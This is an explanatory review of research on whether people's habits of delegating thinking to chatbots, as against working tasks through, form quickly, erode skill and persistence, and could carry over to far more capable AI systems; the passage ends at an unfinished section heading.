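# How everyday habits of using chatbots could shape relations with far more capable AI systems

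## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. People use chatbots to write messages, fix code, study, make small decisions and talk over their troubles. Most regular users have habits in how they use them. Some researchers, company staff and commentators suspect that these habits will shape how people deal with AI systems much more capable than today's.

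Suppose a woman who manages a dental practice uses a chatbot for everyday tasks. On Monday she pastes in a patient's emailed complaint about a bill, asks for a reply and sends what comes back. On Wednesday she uploads two quotes for a new phone system, asks which to take and signs the one it recommends. On Thursday a spreadsheet shows the wrong total, and she pastes in the chatbot's formula without reading it. On Saturday she asks what to write to her sister after a quarrel and sends the chatbot's answer.

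In a second version of the same week, she drafts her own reply to the patient and asks the chatbot where the draft sounds defensive. She works out what the practice needs from a phone system, picks a quote, and asks the chatbot for the best case against her choice. She asks only for a hint about where to look in the spreadsheet. She talks the quarrel over with the chatbot and then writes to her sister in her own words. The jobs get done in both versions, but the first is quicker.

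Both weeks are plausible. In *When Agency Slips Away*, Vishnoi describes a similar mix of emails, drafts and Python scripts, and the pleasure of coding again after years away. The message to the sister also has real counterparts. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with AI assistants, documents users who appeared to follow complete scripts for personal decisions word for word.

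She delegates in the first week and works things through in the second. According to the conjecture, she will bring whichever habit becomes routine to far more capable systems. As many people do the same, their private routines will become a social expectation that is hard to change by the time anyone has good reason to change it. The conjecture doesn't require delegation to be the bad habit. Someone who insists on working everything through might end up overruling a system that is right far more often than she is.

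### What "far more capable" means

A far more capable system here means one that does better than its user, and any expert the user could consult, at most intellectual work. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* estimated in October 2025 that well over 1 billion people a month already used standalone AI tools. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) put OpenAI alone past that mark in July 2026, and by late September OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave the figure as 1.2 billion a week. The products also now do more than answer questions. At the same event, OpenAI introduced Dots, which are agents, or AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little or no direction. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps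 and keeps working after the user has closed the chat. A far more capable system would differ from a chatbot in three ways that affect habits: people could not check its work, it would act on its own, and it might start the conversation.

Chatbots have already begun, in a modest way, to act alone and to start conversations. *ChatGPT Dots* (Hoeijmakers, 2026), a user's account of the first few days, observes that in most dealings with AI "we initiate the conversation" and decide when to come back to it, and that Dots changes this. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices a $300 price cut on a television its user bought some weeks ago, looks up the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), in December 2026 OpenAI extended Dots to its cheaper Plus subscription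 at no extra cost and gave Plus users in the United States a way to complete purchases inside ChatGPT, again with their approval.

This matters for the conjecture because the dental manager's habits all begin with her asking for something. When an agent comes to her instead, her part is to approve what it proposes, so the habit most likely to count is whether she reads the refund request or just taps yes. She could still check a refund if she wanted to, but not an investment plan that beats the best human advisers for reasons none of them can follow.

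### Habit, reliance, norm and lock-in

Delegation means having the AI do a task, or the thinking in it, and adopting the result, as with the reply to the patient. It becomes a habit when a familiar situation triggers it with little deliberation. The manager has a habit if she opens the chatbot when an awkward email arrives, before considering whether she needs it. If she considers the question each time and usually decides to delegate, she is still making a fresh choice and could decide differently tomorrow. Researchers will often be unable to distinguish the two from usage logs alone.

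Reliance is how much a person's results depend on the AI, whether or not that is wise. A translator who produces five times as many pages with AI as without it relies on it heavily, even if she checks every line.

A norm is a shared expectation about how people do or should behave, which approval and disapproval uphold. Baronchelli (2024), in *Shaping new norms for AI*, gives a recent example from scientific publishing, where authors now face an informal expectation that they will declare any use of ChatGPT to edit their text. (Baronchelli's own use of the word is broader and takes in laws.)

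Path dependence describes a process whose outcome depends on early, possibly accidental, steps. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) describe a user who types a generic request, gets a mediocre summary, concludes that the AI can do no better, and never learns to ask differently. Lock-in is a state that has become very hard or impossible to leave, even if people would prefer another. The user is not yet locked in, since one better request would correct the mistake. A clinic that has shredded its paper files and let go the clerk who understood them is locked in to its records software, even if the vendor doubles the price. Economists developed both ideas to explain how technologies such as the QWERTY keyboard became dominant.

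### The five links, and what would break them

For the claim to hold, people have to form habits in how they use chatbots. Zhu and colleagues think they do, and propose treating a person's use of a chatbot as "a habit to be shaped" rather than a course of steady learning. But their chat logs capture how people word their opening requests, and someone can word every request the same way while still deciding task by task how much thinking to hand over. If the same people kept delegating trivial tasks and working through important ones, and adjusted readily as the stakes changed, that would refute the link, because they would have no general habit to carry over to more capable systems.

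The habits must then reinforce themselves, so that each use makes the next more likely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that every decision to rely on AI makes acting without it slightly harder. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a system that can only talk gains influence over events as its user stops second-guessing it, and the system's own answers drive how quickly that happens. This link would fail if months of heavy use left people no more inclined to delegate than before, or if the errors they ran into reliably led them to start checking again.

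A person who does badly on the day the chatbot is down may have lost a skill, or may simply be missing a useful tool, as a carpenter is slow without a power saw. A test has to distinguish the two, because only a lost skill makes the next act of delegation more likely in the way the conjecture requires. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) insist on this distinction in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*. They also argue for comparing people with different histories of use, because a before-and-after comparison doesn't account for how a person would have changed anyway.

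Private habits also have to spread into norms and product design. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026), in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, assert that habits people form with language models "do not stay on-screen". *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) instead treats the spread of such patterns through communities as an open empirical question. Baronchelli's account of how norms arise gives reason to take the possibility seriously. Several conventions may compete for a long time with no clear leader before one, not necessarily the best, quickly takes over. Lasting variety would count against spread. Similar offices with similar tools would keep differing, some delegating nearly everything and others very little, with nobody feeling pressure to conform and no change in the products to suit the majority.

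Carry-over means applying a habit learned with one system to a more capable one. It is what makes the conjecture interesting, and it is the hardest link to test because the far more capable systems do not exist yet. The nearest substitute is to watch people move from an older model to a newer one, or from a chatbot to an agent. If their earlier way of working did not predict their later one, that would count against carry-over. A match would not be enough to establish it, though, because some people delegate as readily to colleagues and accountants as to software, and they would delegate to both systems without having learned the habit from the first. A clean test would randomly assign people to delegate or to work things through on the first system, then give everyone the second and let them use it as they chose.

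Last, the habits must persist when people need to change them. This condition would fail if users quickly dropped a routine, for example within weeks of a well-publicised failure. Asking people whether they want to change may be a poor measure of persistence. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) describes a theoretical end state, "preference inversion", in which a person experiences dependence as a preference and no longer wants the old ability back. This state is hard to identify, because a contented user who has lost an ability looks from outside like one who has made a sensible choice. Persistence in individuals may also matter less than it seems, because a population can change while its members stay the same. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that individual chatbot users tended to keep their habits while the user base as a whole drifted towards the behaviour of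 its most active members.

### Fixing the outcome or tilting it

The conjecture has a strong reading, in which early habits fix how people later use far more capable AI, and a weak reading, in which early habits only influence it. Suppose, for illustration, that people who started out delegating hand over 80 percent of their tasks to today's chatbots, and people who started out working things through hand over 30 percent. Both groups then get the same far more capable system. The strong reading holds if the shares stay at 80 and 30 percent regardless of the new system's merits and what people learn about it. The weak reading holds if the shares move to 90 and 75 percent, because early habit still makes some difference. If both groups end up at 90 percent, early habit made no difference.

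The last possibility is a serious rival to the conjecture. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) predicts that people will outsource more decisions as AI gets smarter, up to the point where deciding for oneself only brings worse results. On that account, AI capability alone explains the delegation. Heavy delegation in 2035 would then be no evidence for the conjecture, because a society that had spent the 2020s carefully working things through would have ended up delegating just as much.

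A tilt requires only that habits form, carry over and last for a while. The habits don't have to reinforce themselves, since inertia would be enough to sustain them, and they don't have to become a norm, since a billion people can each carry a private habit forward. The strong reading requires all five links. Unless habits reinforce themselves, nothing sustains early differences against new experience, and unless they spread, anyone who wants to live differently will find plenty of others already doing so.

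### Who has made the claim

The statement closest to the whole conjecture comes from public commentary. Simpol's *The Quiet Construction of Artificial Intelligence*, an undated column on a Philippine website, argues that everyday uses of AI "establish the habits through which more powerful systems will operate". It argues that patterns of reliance shape expectations, expectations shape design, and design shapes the terms on which people will accept and trust larger systems. Its only evidence for these steps is a study of what people use ChatGPT for.

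People at AI labs have made similar claims, mostly about feelings and manners. Joanne Jang (2025) wrote *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, about emotional attachment, while she led model behaviour and policy at OpenAI. She argued that the way people frame these relationships now "will set a tone", and that careless wording or product design could send them "off on the wrong foot". Popular Science's *Researchers worry about AI turning humans into jerks* reported an earlier worry among OpenAI's safety researchers that talking to GPT-4o could influence social norms between people. Anthropic suggested that its own engineers' experience of working with AI might be a "harbinger of broader societal transformation". That is a guess about who changes first, and it leaves open whether habit or capability causes the change.

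Among research papers, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) makes the boldest claim about timing. It reports that repeated exposure to relationship-seeking AI can shift people from seeing the AI as a tool to seeing it as a friend, and can create later demand for AI companionship. It concludes that early deployment decisions fall in a "critical window" for how society relates to AI. Because the paper concerns developers' decisions and the habit of companionship, it supports the conjecture about delegation only by analogy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* does discuss delegation, and describes "path dependence toward ever-greater automation".

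*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the clearest statement of the strong reading. It predicts "irreversible entanglement", in which nobody can separate essential infrastructure from AI without risking collapse, and people no longer have the skills to take back command. This is lock-in on the scale of a civilisation. But in this account competition drives most of the entanglement, because those who refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind those who accept. Personal habits play little part, so a population with excellent habits could end up just as entangled.

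Competition can also break habits. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) makes a parallel argument about the systems themselves, that the behavioural dispositions developers choose for AI today could have large effects later. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI character is a big deal*, gives the main objection as competitive pressure, which would erase the effects of today's choices, and includes path dependence among its replies. The objection applies at least as well to users. If an employer pays for results and a new system rewards a different way of working, the dental manager may have to drop her 2026 routine within months, however comfortable it has become.

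## How quickly do people settle into one way of using a chatbot?

People settle on a way of wording their requests within about five conversations. There is less evidence on whether they settle as quickly on how much of the thinking to hand over to the chatbot, which is the habit the conjecture depends on.

### How long an ordinary habit takes

Psychologists broadly agree that a habit forms when someone repeats an action in the same situation until that situation, called the cue, is enough to set it off. For the dental manager, the cue is an awkward email. The role of reward is less settled. An older view held that repetition builds a habit only when a reward follows. Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2009), in *How are habits formed*, point out that an action that is pleasant in itself may not need an outside reward each time. Chatbots supply a reward quickly in any case, since the reply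 to the patient is ready in seconds.

Lally and colleagues asked 96 volunteers, nearly all of them postgraduate students, to choose one healthy action and do it after the same daily cue for 84 days, such as eating a piece of fruit with lunch or running for 15 minutes before dinner. The volunteers regularly rated how automatically they did it, from 0 to 42. The researchers then fitted an exponential curve to each person's scores, on which early repetitions add the most and the score gradually levels off. At the study's median speed, half of the rise comes in the first 16 or 17 days.

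The median time to reach 95 percent of the final level was 66 days, and individual times ranged from 18 to 254. These figures cover only 39 of the 82 people who supplied enough data, because the others' scores did not follow the curve closely. The study lasted 84 days, so any longer time is a projection. Missing a single day made almost no difference, but about half of the volunteers did not perform the action consistently enough to form a habit, even though they had chosen the action themselves and wanted the habit.

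We can't infer much about chatbots from the number of days, because an office worker may meet the cue ten times before lunch. The complexity of the action probably matters more. Volunteers who took up exercise needed a median of 91 days, compared with 59 for those who took up drinking water or something similar, though the groups were too small to establish the difference. Lally and colleagues also mention a theory that people who repeat a complicated action get quick at it but keep adjusting it to the goal, rather than forming a habit. Opening the chatbot is about as simple as pouring a glass of water, so the manager could easily do it without thinking and still judge each time whether to send the response.

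*Time to Form a Habit*, a later review of studies of health habits, reports that habits grow stronger when people choose them for themselves. One experiment it covers found that a time of day cues a habit about as well as a daily routine does. Most private use of chatbots is self-chosen, so this evidence suggests it is a good candidate for habit, perhaps a better one than use that an employer requires.

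### Wording settles within a few sessions

Zhu and colleagues studied how routines form outside the laboratory by analysing chat logs that people had agreed to share while using a public website between April 2023 and May 2024. The logs held 139,535 conversations from 7,955 users, distinguished by anonymised internet address. The researchers based most of their measurements of change on 2,032 core users, who had at least ten conversations spread over at least 15 days.

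The researchers looked only at the first message of each session and separated what a person asked for from how the person asked. In "Please write a Python program that sorts these names", the program is the task, and "Please" and the sentence structure are the phrasing. One user started out with "Please" and "I need" and within seven sessions was typing bare tasks. The researchers converted tasks and phrasings into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. They counted a phrasing as a new type if it was more than a set distance from every type the user had already produced, and did the same for tasks.

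The number of task types grew steadily, by roughly two for every three sessions, while the number of phrasing types rose quickly at first and then hardly at all. Between five and twenty sessions, the fitted formulas give a rise from about four to about 14 task types, but only from about two to about three and a half phrasing types. Users' successive messages also grew more alike over time. This trend nearly vanished when the researchers shuffled the order of each person's sessions, so it reflects a change with experience rather than just a growing number of messages.

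Core users tended to keep using words from their first five sessions. Those who had typed "please" early on used it in 29 percent of their later opening messages, against 2.5 percent for those who had not. Zhu and colleagues tested 13 such words and phrases, and people who used one early were between 5.7 times (for "I") and 49.4 times (for "hi") more likely to use it later. For comparison, they ran the same test on the letter b and the comma, which don't reflect how a person approaches a chatbot, and found ratios of only 2.2 and 2.4.

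The ratios could simply reflect that polite people stay polite. Zhu and colleagues tried to rule this out with a statistical model that gives each user a personal baseline for each word, and early use still strongly predicted later use. But this control is weaker than it looks because it assumes that a user's baseline is unrelated to whether the word appeared early. Someone who says "please" to everyone is more likely to type it in both the second session and the fiftieth. The researchers acknowledge that their data cannot show causation.

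Users' phrasings did not become more alike over time. The average distance between two people's phrasings stayed at about 0.156, while the distance between one person's successive phrasings was 0.08 to 0.11. If practice had been teaching everyone the best way to ask, their phrasings should have converged. Zhu and colleagues suggest that they didn't because chatbots give passable answers even to clumsy requests.

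The same logs contain signs that one person can keep more than one routine. People worded requests for emotional support quite differently from their other requests, and the gap was nearly twice as large as random grouping would produce. Other kinds of task, such as coding and editing, stood out less.

Wording also changed when the model did. The website had offered GPT-3.5 from the start and added the more capable GPT-4 in October 2023, and 246 users had more than three sessions with each. Their last few opening messages to GPT-3.5 were nearly identical. Their first few to GPT-4 differed from those about as much as a beginner's early messages differ from each other. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a return to exploring, but their measure compares the new messages only with the old ones, so a user who switched from one fixed style to another would produce the same result. These users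 had also chosen to try the new model and may have brought different tasks to it. Even if they only switched styles, wording that had looked settled changed within a few sessions.

None of this measures reliance, since "Please write a reply to this patient" and "Write a reply to this patient" delegate the same amount of thinking. The study also leaves out everything after the opening, so it misses whether someone accepts the first answer or argues with it for twenty messages. ChatGPT had been public since November 2022, so some of these people had surely used a chatbot before their first logged session. The models were also much weaker than today's. The finding of about five sessions is good evidence that people stop experimenting with wording early. It should also make a similar pattern in delegation more plausible, but I would not put much more weight on it than that.

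### Longer-standing users delegate less

Anthropic (2026) examined a week of Claude use in February 2026 with software that sorts conversations by how the user and Claude share the work. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to go back and forth with Claude over a piece of work, and much less likely to hand over a task with a bare instruction. The share of their use that was for work was also 7 percentage points higher.

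Their conversations also succeeded more often, as judged by Claude. The raw gap was about 5 percentage points. Longer-term users might have brought easier tasks, so Anthropic compared people within the same narrowly defined task, and the gap shrank to about 3 points. The gap was about 4 points when the comparison also accounted for the model, the purpose of the conversation and the user's country.

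If people learn from experience to work with Claude instead of handing tasks over to it, the conjecture is weaker, because their first routine would not last. Anthropic thinks learning is a possible explanation, but it names others that would produce the same figures even if nobody had changed. One is a cohort effect, in which people who signed up early may have been different from the start. Some may have been programmers, for example, who would have checked the output anyway.

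Another is survivorship, since the comparison leaves out everyone who has quit. Suppose 100 people sign up, half of whom delegate and half of whom work things through. Over the next six months, 30 of the delegators and 10 of the others quit. Of the 60 who remain, 40 work things through, so their share has risen from 50 percent to 67 percent even though no one has learned to use the chatbot differently.

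There is some reason to take departures seriously as an explanation. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues studied, people whose first few phrasings were more varied kept using the site for longer, so those who stayed were not a random sample of those who came. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found a drift in the user base, which also gives this explanation some support. To separate learning from the other two explanations, a study would need to follow the same people from the day they sign up and count those who leave.

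### How much people delegate now

In November 2025, 52 percent of conversations on Claude's chat service were collaborative and 45 percent were automated, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. The collaborative share rose slightly again by February. Anthropic counts a conversation as automated if the user gives an instruction and leaves the rest to Claude, or only sends the result back for changes ("make it more casual"). It counts a conversation as collaborative if the user works on something with Claude in turns, has Claude check their work, or uses Claude to learn. Most requests that reach Claude through other companies' software are automated, as one would expect when a program sends them.

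If people delegate the task in about half of conversations, half of the users might delegate everything and the other half nothing, or every user might delegate about half of the time, depending on the job. Only the first would be a general habit. The published shares are of conversations rather than users, so they fit both possibilities.

How people use a chatbot also depends heavily on the product. In its newest usage report, based on data from spring 2026, Anthropic compared Claude Code, its agent for programming, with its chat service and Cowork, a product for longer office tasks. When people produced a blog post or an article in chat or Cowork, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session contained a single human message. Anthropic also rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code averaged 0.37 points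 higher. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. A gap remained when Anthropic compared only conversations that used the same model.

The comparison can't show whether a person's way of working comes from the product or the person, because it doesn't follow the same person from one product to the other, and people who like to delegate may pick Claude Code in the first place. An effect of the product would fit the psychology, where a habit depends on its cue. But the same report also found differences between people. Anthropic linked the survey answers of about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions, and among people in similar occupations, the automated share was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men.

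OpenAI's figures can't settle the matter, because their categories don't separate delegating a question from working it through. OpenAI sorts ChatGPT messages into asking, where the user wants information; doing, where the user wants ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task; and expressing, where the user wants neither. If the dental manager asks which phone system to buy and signs for the one ChatGPT names, her message counts as asking, even though she has handed over the decision. Having ChatGPT write the best case against her own choice counts as doing, even though she is still working the question through. So a rise in doing would not necessarily mean that people were delegating more.

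### A routine that outlasted its reason

An experiment, unlike usage records, can show that an early way of behaving causes a later one. The closest one so far uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had people respond to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people. They told a randomly chosen group that an AI would learn from their answers. That group refused more offers of $3 or less than the others did, but treated the fairer offers the same way. In a second experiment, people training an AI again refused more of the low offers, even when they would never meet that AI.

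*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers invited participants back to play again and told them that this time their answers would not train any AI, but those who had trained one before kept up their changed behaviour. Treiman and colleagues conclude that it had become habitual, and Ho told Communications of the ACM the same in *Role Reversals*.

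I think "habitual" is too strong. The first experiment in the 2023 paper took six minutes, far less than the weeks that Lally's volunteers needed. Someone might play the same way twice because they want to be consistent, or because the first session convinced them that $3 out of $10 is an insult. Kool told WashU that the participants may not have been thinking about the future at all, and that training an AI may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The stakes were also small. The bonus in the 2023 experiment was 5 percent of one round's winnings, so refusing $3 put 15 cents at risk.

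Unlike any of the usage data, the study used random assignment. A short experience with AI changed what people did later, even after the reason for the change had gone, but nobody in the study handed over any thinking to the AI.

### What young adults say about their own use

People can at least report in interviews and questionnaires whether they reach for a chatbot before deciding to. For *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) questioned 290 people in the United States aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least once a week. They recruited participants in the summer of 2025 through a paid research site and a newsletter for interns. 74 of the 290 agreed that they felt dependent on AI chatbots.

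Those 74 typically used chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week. Session length did not distinguish the groups. This is consistent with the dependence they describe being a habit, since a habit affects how often a cue sends someone to the chatbot more than how long they stay. One participant described AI as the first thing that comes to mind when a question arises, and another could not start a project without brainstorming with it. A third went to chatbots "too quickly", despite knowing it would probably be better to do the work unaided. That last remark is the clearest sign of habit in the study, because the person was acting against their own judgment.

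Some respondents also described rewards. Two students mentioned getting better grades since they began handing schoolwork to AI. A programmer who now mostly reviews AI-written code gave a more calculating reason: "spending hours unaided on a problem has a low return on investment." This may be a considered choice that the programmer would reverse if the returns changed, but they also worried about losing skill.

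Many participants who felt dependent, or who described a dependent friend or relative, spoke of using chatbots for everything, including restaurants, homework, health, quarrels and even a daily routine for someone's children. If these accounts are accurate, some young people already have the general habit that the conjecture needs, not just a separate routine for each task. They are a minority, though, even among weekly users. Feeling dependent also did not match responses to existing questionnaires for AI dependence, where the 74 tended to disagree with the statements. Milton and colleagues blame the questionnaires, which borrow heavily from addiction research. But people could equally be using "dependent" to mean something milder, such as using a handy tool a lot and feeling slightly guilty about it.

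## What does handing over the thinking do to people's skill and persistence?

People who ask a chatbot for an answer usually accept it, even when it is wrong. In several experiments, people who had used a chatbot did somewhat worse than others when they worked alone a few minutes later, and the gap was largest for those who had asked it for answers. People who asked it for explanations often learned as much as people without a chatbot, and sometimes more. Most of this evidence concerns skills people were still learning, and much less of it concerns skills they already have, such as the dental manager's ability to write a tactful email.

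### Accepting wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants. Participants were given seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but the answer is five.

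Most participants had a chatbot next to the question and could use it or ignore it. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, people without a chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0 percent when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average compared with 65 for people without a chatbot, and their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

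People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. Across all the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, including those where people didn't consult it, they followed it about 42 percent of the time. Some of them would have made the same mistake alone, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the tempting one and people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The 15-point drop in accuracy is therefore a better measure of the harm than the 80 percent.

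### Surrender and offloading

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which the person uses the AI to reduce mental work but still steers and judges the result. The dental manager surrenders if she pastes in the chatbot's spreadsheet formula without reading it, but offloads if she first tests the formula on a row she has added up herself.

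Shaw and Nave separated surrender from offloading by looking only at puzzles where someone had consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. They counted following that answer as surrender, and rejecting it and then solving the puzzle as offloading. Across the experiments, 73 percent of these cases were surrender and 20 percent were offloading. In the other 7 percent, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

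This method sorts people by their final answer rather than by how they reached it. Someone who reads the chatbot's explanation carefully and finds it convincing counts as surrendering, and so does someone who had already settled on ten cents. So the 73 percent is best treated as an upper limit on surrender in these cases. The method also can't detect surrender when the chatbot is right, because people who check the answer and people who copy it both end up with five cents.

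The third experiment tested whether pay and feedback would make people more careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent for the other participants. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad rather than more suspicious in general. Because the pay and the feedback came together, the experiment can't show which mattered.

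This result is mixed evidence for the conjecture. People changed how readily they accepted the chatbot's answers within a few minutes when the stakes changed, which suggests that acceptance is not a rigid habit. But even with money at risk and constant reminders that the chatbot made mistakes, when people consulted it and it was wrong, they still followed it on well over half of the puzzles.

Shaw and Nave also point out that deferring to a system can be sensible if the system is usually right. They designed their chatbot to be wrong about half the time, but participants who had found chatbots reliable elsewhere had some reason to trust it at first.

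People can keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a medical-training experiment by Vicente and colleagues (2025) in which an AI gave good advice on most cases but was consistently wrong about one type. When participants later worked without the AI, those who had received its advice got 26 percent of the cases of that type wrong, compared with 1 percent for people who had trained without AI. On the other cases, the group that had received AI advice did slightly better.

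### Working alone afterwards

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested what people can do after they lose access to a chatbot. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments, each about 15 minutes long. A randomly chosen group worked on a series of problems with a GPT-5 assistant, which immediately gave them the solution if they typed "answer?". The control group had no AI at any stage. The researchers then removed the assistant and gave both groups three more problems.

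Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on correct answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up. The table shows how each group did on the last three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
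| 2: fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (not a significant difference) |
| 3: reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a flaw that probably exaggerated the gap. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This rule removed 43 of 163 people in the control group but only 6 of 191 in the AI group, where people who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the assistant's answers. The final comparison may therefore have been between an AI group that still included weak solvers and a control group that had lost most of them.

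In the second experiment, everyone first did three easy problems without AI. The researchers excluded anyone who solved none of them, which removed about 12 percent of the AI group and 13 percent of the control group. The control group also had a sidebar of worked examples, which was removed at the same time as the assistant so that both groups lost something from the screen. With these changes, the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

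In the reading experiment, which used practice questions for the SAT, an American college entrance test, the AI group did skip significantly more questions. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that fast. The evidence that people do worse alone is thus fairly consistent, but the evidence that they give up more easily is weaker, since it comes from the reading experiment and the flawed first one.

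Neither group had AI at the end, so the lack of a useful tool can't fully explain the gap between them. The gap could reflect missed practice rather than harm from using AI. People in the control group had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems by themselves, while many in the AI group had mostly seen answers.

### Who lost, and why that is hard to interpret

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. Sixty-one percent said they had mainly used it to get answers, 27 percent said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12 percent said they had not used it. On the last three problems, those who had asked for answers solved 65 percent and skipped 13 percent. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, about as well as the control group.

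People chose how to use the assistant, so we can't conclude from this that asking for answers does the harm and asking for hints is safe. Those who wanted answers may have been less able or less interested from the start. Liu and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups on the three easy problems at the beginning, but so few easy problems can be too crude a test to detect such differences.

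The people who ignored the assistant solved 89 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent for the control group, although both groups had worked without AI. An assistant they hadn't used is unlikely to have made them better at fractions, so they were probably stronger or keener to begin with, and some of those who asked for answers were probably weaker or less keen.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people who had requested AI help later got 3.42 items right per minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not. The same problem applies here, because weaker solvers may have asked for help more often.

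A better test assigns people at random to different ways of using the same AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found six experiments that did something close to this, for example by withholding answers or having learners take notes. In four, learners steered towards working things through did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). The other two found no clear gain. These experiments provide causal evidence that the way people use a chatbot affects what they learn, although they didn't test the comparison that Liu and colleagues made.

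### Better practice without better exams

Learning researchers distinguish performance (how well someone does during practice) from learning (what they retain later). A chatbot can improve performance without improving learning. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that AI companies' usage data record tasks and results but can't show whether anyone has become better at working without the AI.

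Fan describes a mathematics trial of about 1,000 high-school students in which Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some students an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot to use while practising. These students scored 48 percent higher in practice than students without AI, but 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127 percent, with no detectable loss on the exam.

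The exam loss is less certain than it first appeared. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reproduced the published figures from the original data, but pointed out that whole classrooms had received the same treatment. The comparison therefore rests on 44 classrooms, only 13 of which had the ordinary chatbot. With methods suited to so few classrooms, the gain in practice remained statistically significant, but the loss in the exam did not. If the chatbot had no effect on exam scores, a difference that large would still turn up about one time in ten. The trial does firmly establish that students with the ordinary chatbot did much better in practice but not detectably better in the exam.

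*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a clearer loss among people who already knew how to program. Fifty-two programmers completed two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI, and the group given the assistant for the tasks scored 17 percent lower.

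The AI group was not significantly faster on average either. Some people spent more than 30 percent of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because it ran into errors and had to fix them.

The researchers also watched recordings of everyone's screens and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three of them, people asked the assistant for explanations or asked it conceptual questions, and the average quiz scores ranged from 65 to 86 percent. In the other three, people relied on the assistant to write or repair the code, and the averages ranged from 24 to 39 percent. The people who delegated everything finished fastest. These comparisons have the same weakness as those of Liu and colleagues, and the groups are also small, with about 26 people divided among six patterns.

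Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and supported the research through its fellowship programme, also published the result on its website. The company describes the skill as the ability to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes work. If delegation weakens that skill, people will find it harder to supervise the systems they delegate to.

### Learning more with a chatbot

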